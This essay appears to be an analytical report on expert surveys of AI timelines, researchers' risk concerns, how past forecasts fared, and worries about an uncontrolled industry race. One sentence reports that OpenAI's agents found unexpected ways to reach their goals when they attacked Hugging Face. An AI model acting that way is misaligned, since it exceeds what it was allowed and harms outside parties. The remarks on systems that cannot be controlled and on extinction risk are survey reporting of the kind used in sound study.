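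AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of typing and calculating, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons and priests. A headline that gives only one of the dates conveys far more certainty than the researchers' answers support.

Even the date for a single question depends on the method of calculation. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 at 60, 50 and 10 percent. An analyst who uses the year in which the middle researcher's probability reaches 50 percent will report 2040. The average probability for that year is 40 percent, so an analyst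 who averages the curves will report a later date. The forecasts also assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", which leaves out war and perhaps a long political pause.

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked what traits some AI systems would have by 2043. Most respondents thought it likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. That forecast has already come true, since OpenAI's agents did this when they attacked Hugging Face. Neither the forecast nor the attack settles whether such systems have goals of their own.

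The 2024 answers about risk are more useful for separating the claim that AI has no aims of its own from the claim that it benefits people. Portfolio reports that 83 percent of researchers saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, 77 percent in the manipulation of public opinion, and 46 percent in powerful AI with badly chosen goals. More researchers were this concerned about how people might use AI than about what AI might pursue by itself.

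The median researcher still gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, up from 5 percent in 2023. Yet when another team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their greatest worry, only 3 percent named an existential threat, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 percent. These results are compatible, because someone can believe in a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about other harms.

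Researchers were also evenly split on how fast AI should develop over the next five years. Thirty-four percent said faster progress would make them most optimistic about the future, 34 percent said slower progress, and 29 percent said the current pace. Americans as a whole are much less divided. Only 2 percent told Gottfried and colleagues that AI was advancing too slowly. If AI developed at the pace researchers prefer, it would develop faster than most people want.

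### AGI in 2050, or already here

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting other kinds of events). In spring 2026, it asked them when AGI would arrive, defining AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

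Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI existed. An expert who held both median views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 percent, half of 80 percent. The chance would reach 50 percent only some years after that.

AI Impacts' date of 2042 is earlier than the institute's, even though its definition is harder to meet, since "every task" includes plumbing and surgery. The institute also asked its question more than a year later, after AI had improved considerably, which should have made its date earlier. Both groups may have had sensible reasons for their answers, but people can find a respectable survey to support either an early or a late date.

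Experts give much earlier dates when the definition is looser. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 percent thought such a system already existed and another 24 percent expected one within two years. If AI masters 95 percent of office occupations by 2028 but needs until 2050 for the rest, the researchers who expected such a system within two years and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert would both be right.

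Individual experts are also unsure. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The great majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. Portfolio notes that the public predicted less progress than the experts did in 71 percent of the forecasts. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 AIMS survey, in which Americans guessed that AGI was two years away.

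*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) criticizes a question that made experts choose between a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI by the end of 2030. Someone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes still has to pick it, so the results will make experts look more confident of progress than they are.

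### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts did well when they predicted only a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checked forecasts for five tests of skills used in AI research and found the median forecast mostly "on the money". Epoch AI describes the typical forecaster as a junior AI professional who expects high-level machine intelligence by 2040. Such forecasters follow the field closely and could predict much of a year's progress by extending recent trends.

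Longer-range forecasts have fared worse, usually because AI improved faster than people expected. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave AI about a 9 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it about 2 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Events with a 9 percent chance should happen about one time in eleven, so one such miss proves little. But the institute has since said, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

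Another forecast may come true long before its deadline. In 2025, the panel's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of these problems. If mathematicians confirm that the problem is solved, the forecast will have come true in about a year.

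These misses are a good reason to lean towards earlier dates for abilities that developers can test, but they are a weaker guide to what happens when people use those abilities. Someone who had predicted every score correctly might still have expected more than 37 percent of firms to report an effect on profits by 2026. The forecasts about human control have hardly been tested. Pew's question refers to 2035, and even then it will be hard to score, because nobody has a list of the decisions from which to count "most", or an agreed test of whether people control them "easily".

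### What a date leaves out

Two researchers could both predict high-level machine intelligence in 2042 but disagree about whether demand steers AI. One might expect customers to keep buying more capable agents until machines can do every job, while the other might expect AI companies to build systems that improve themselves, whatever customers want. Researchers who agree that demand steers AI could still name dates fifty years apart because they disagree about how hard the remaining problems are. The date matters mainly because it limits how long governments and developers have to prepare.

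A few studies have asked experts what drives AI's development. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their views. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks and placed competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power among the five likely to cause the most severe harm within five years. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, but gave AI developers and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks. This fits poorly with the idea that users steer AI, since people who could steer it would presumably be less vulnerable and bear more of the responsibility.

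Some researchers also expect customers to matter less as AI does more of the work of building AI. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Their most common fears were that power would become concentrated and that progress would speed up "behind closed doors". Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems that academics don't, but they also have more reason to believe their work is important.

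Governments could still intervene. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) stresses that the choices of societies and governments will help determine which problems AI is designed to solve and who benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Because the order was made under export controls, it may not count as the kind of restriction the question described, but it shows that a government can act quickly.

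Some people who build AI think nobody is deliberately setting its pace. Employees of AI companies raised the issue in a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He warned that both companies were racing to build systems they could not fully control or understand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

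The nonprofit Palisade Research then published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech site SMARTmania, Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative. Members of safety teams were over-represented. The interviews therefore can't show what most employees think, but they are good evidence that some insiders see a race that nobody controls.

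Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that AI companies overstate how much of the problem is one of coordination, and that any of them could simply stop. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports the narrower claim that a company can hold back a product without waiting for its rivals. It is less clear that one company could slow the whole industry, because its customers could switch to a competitor.
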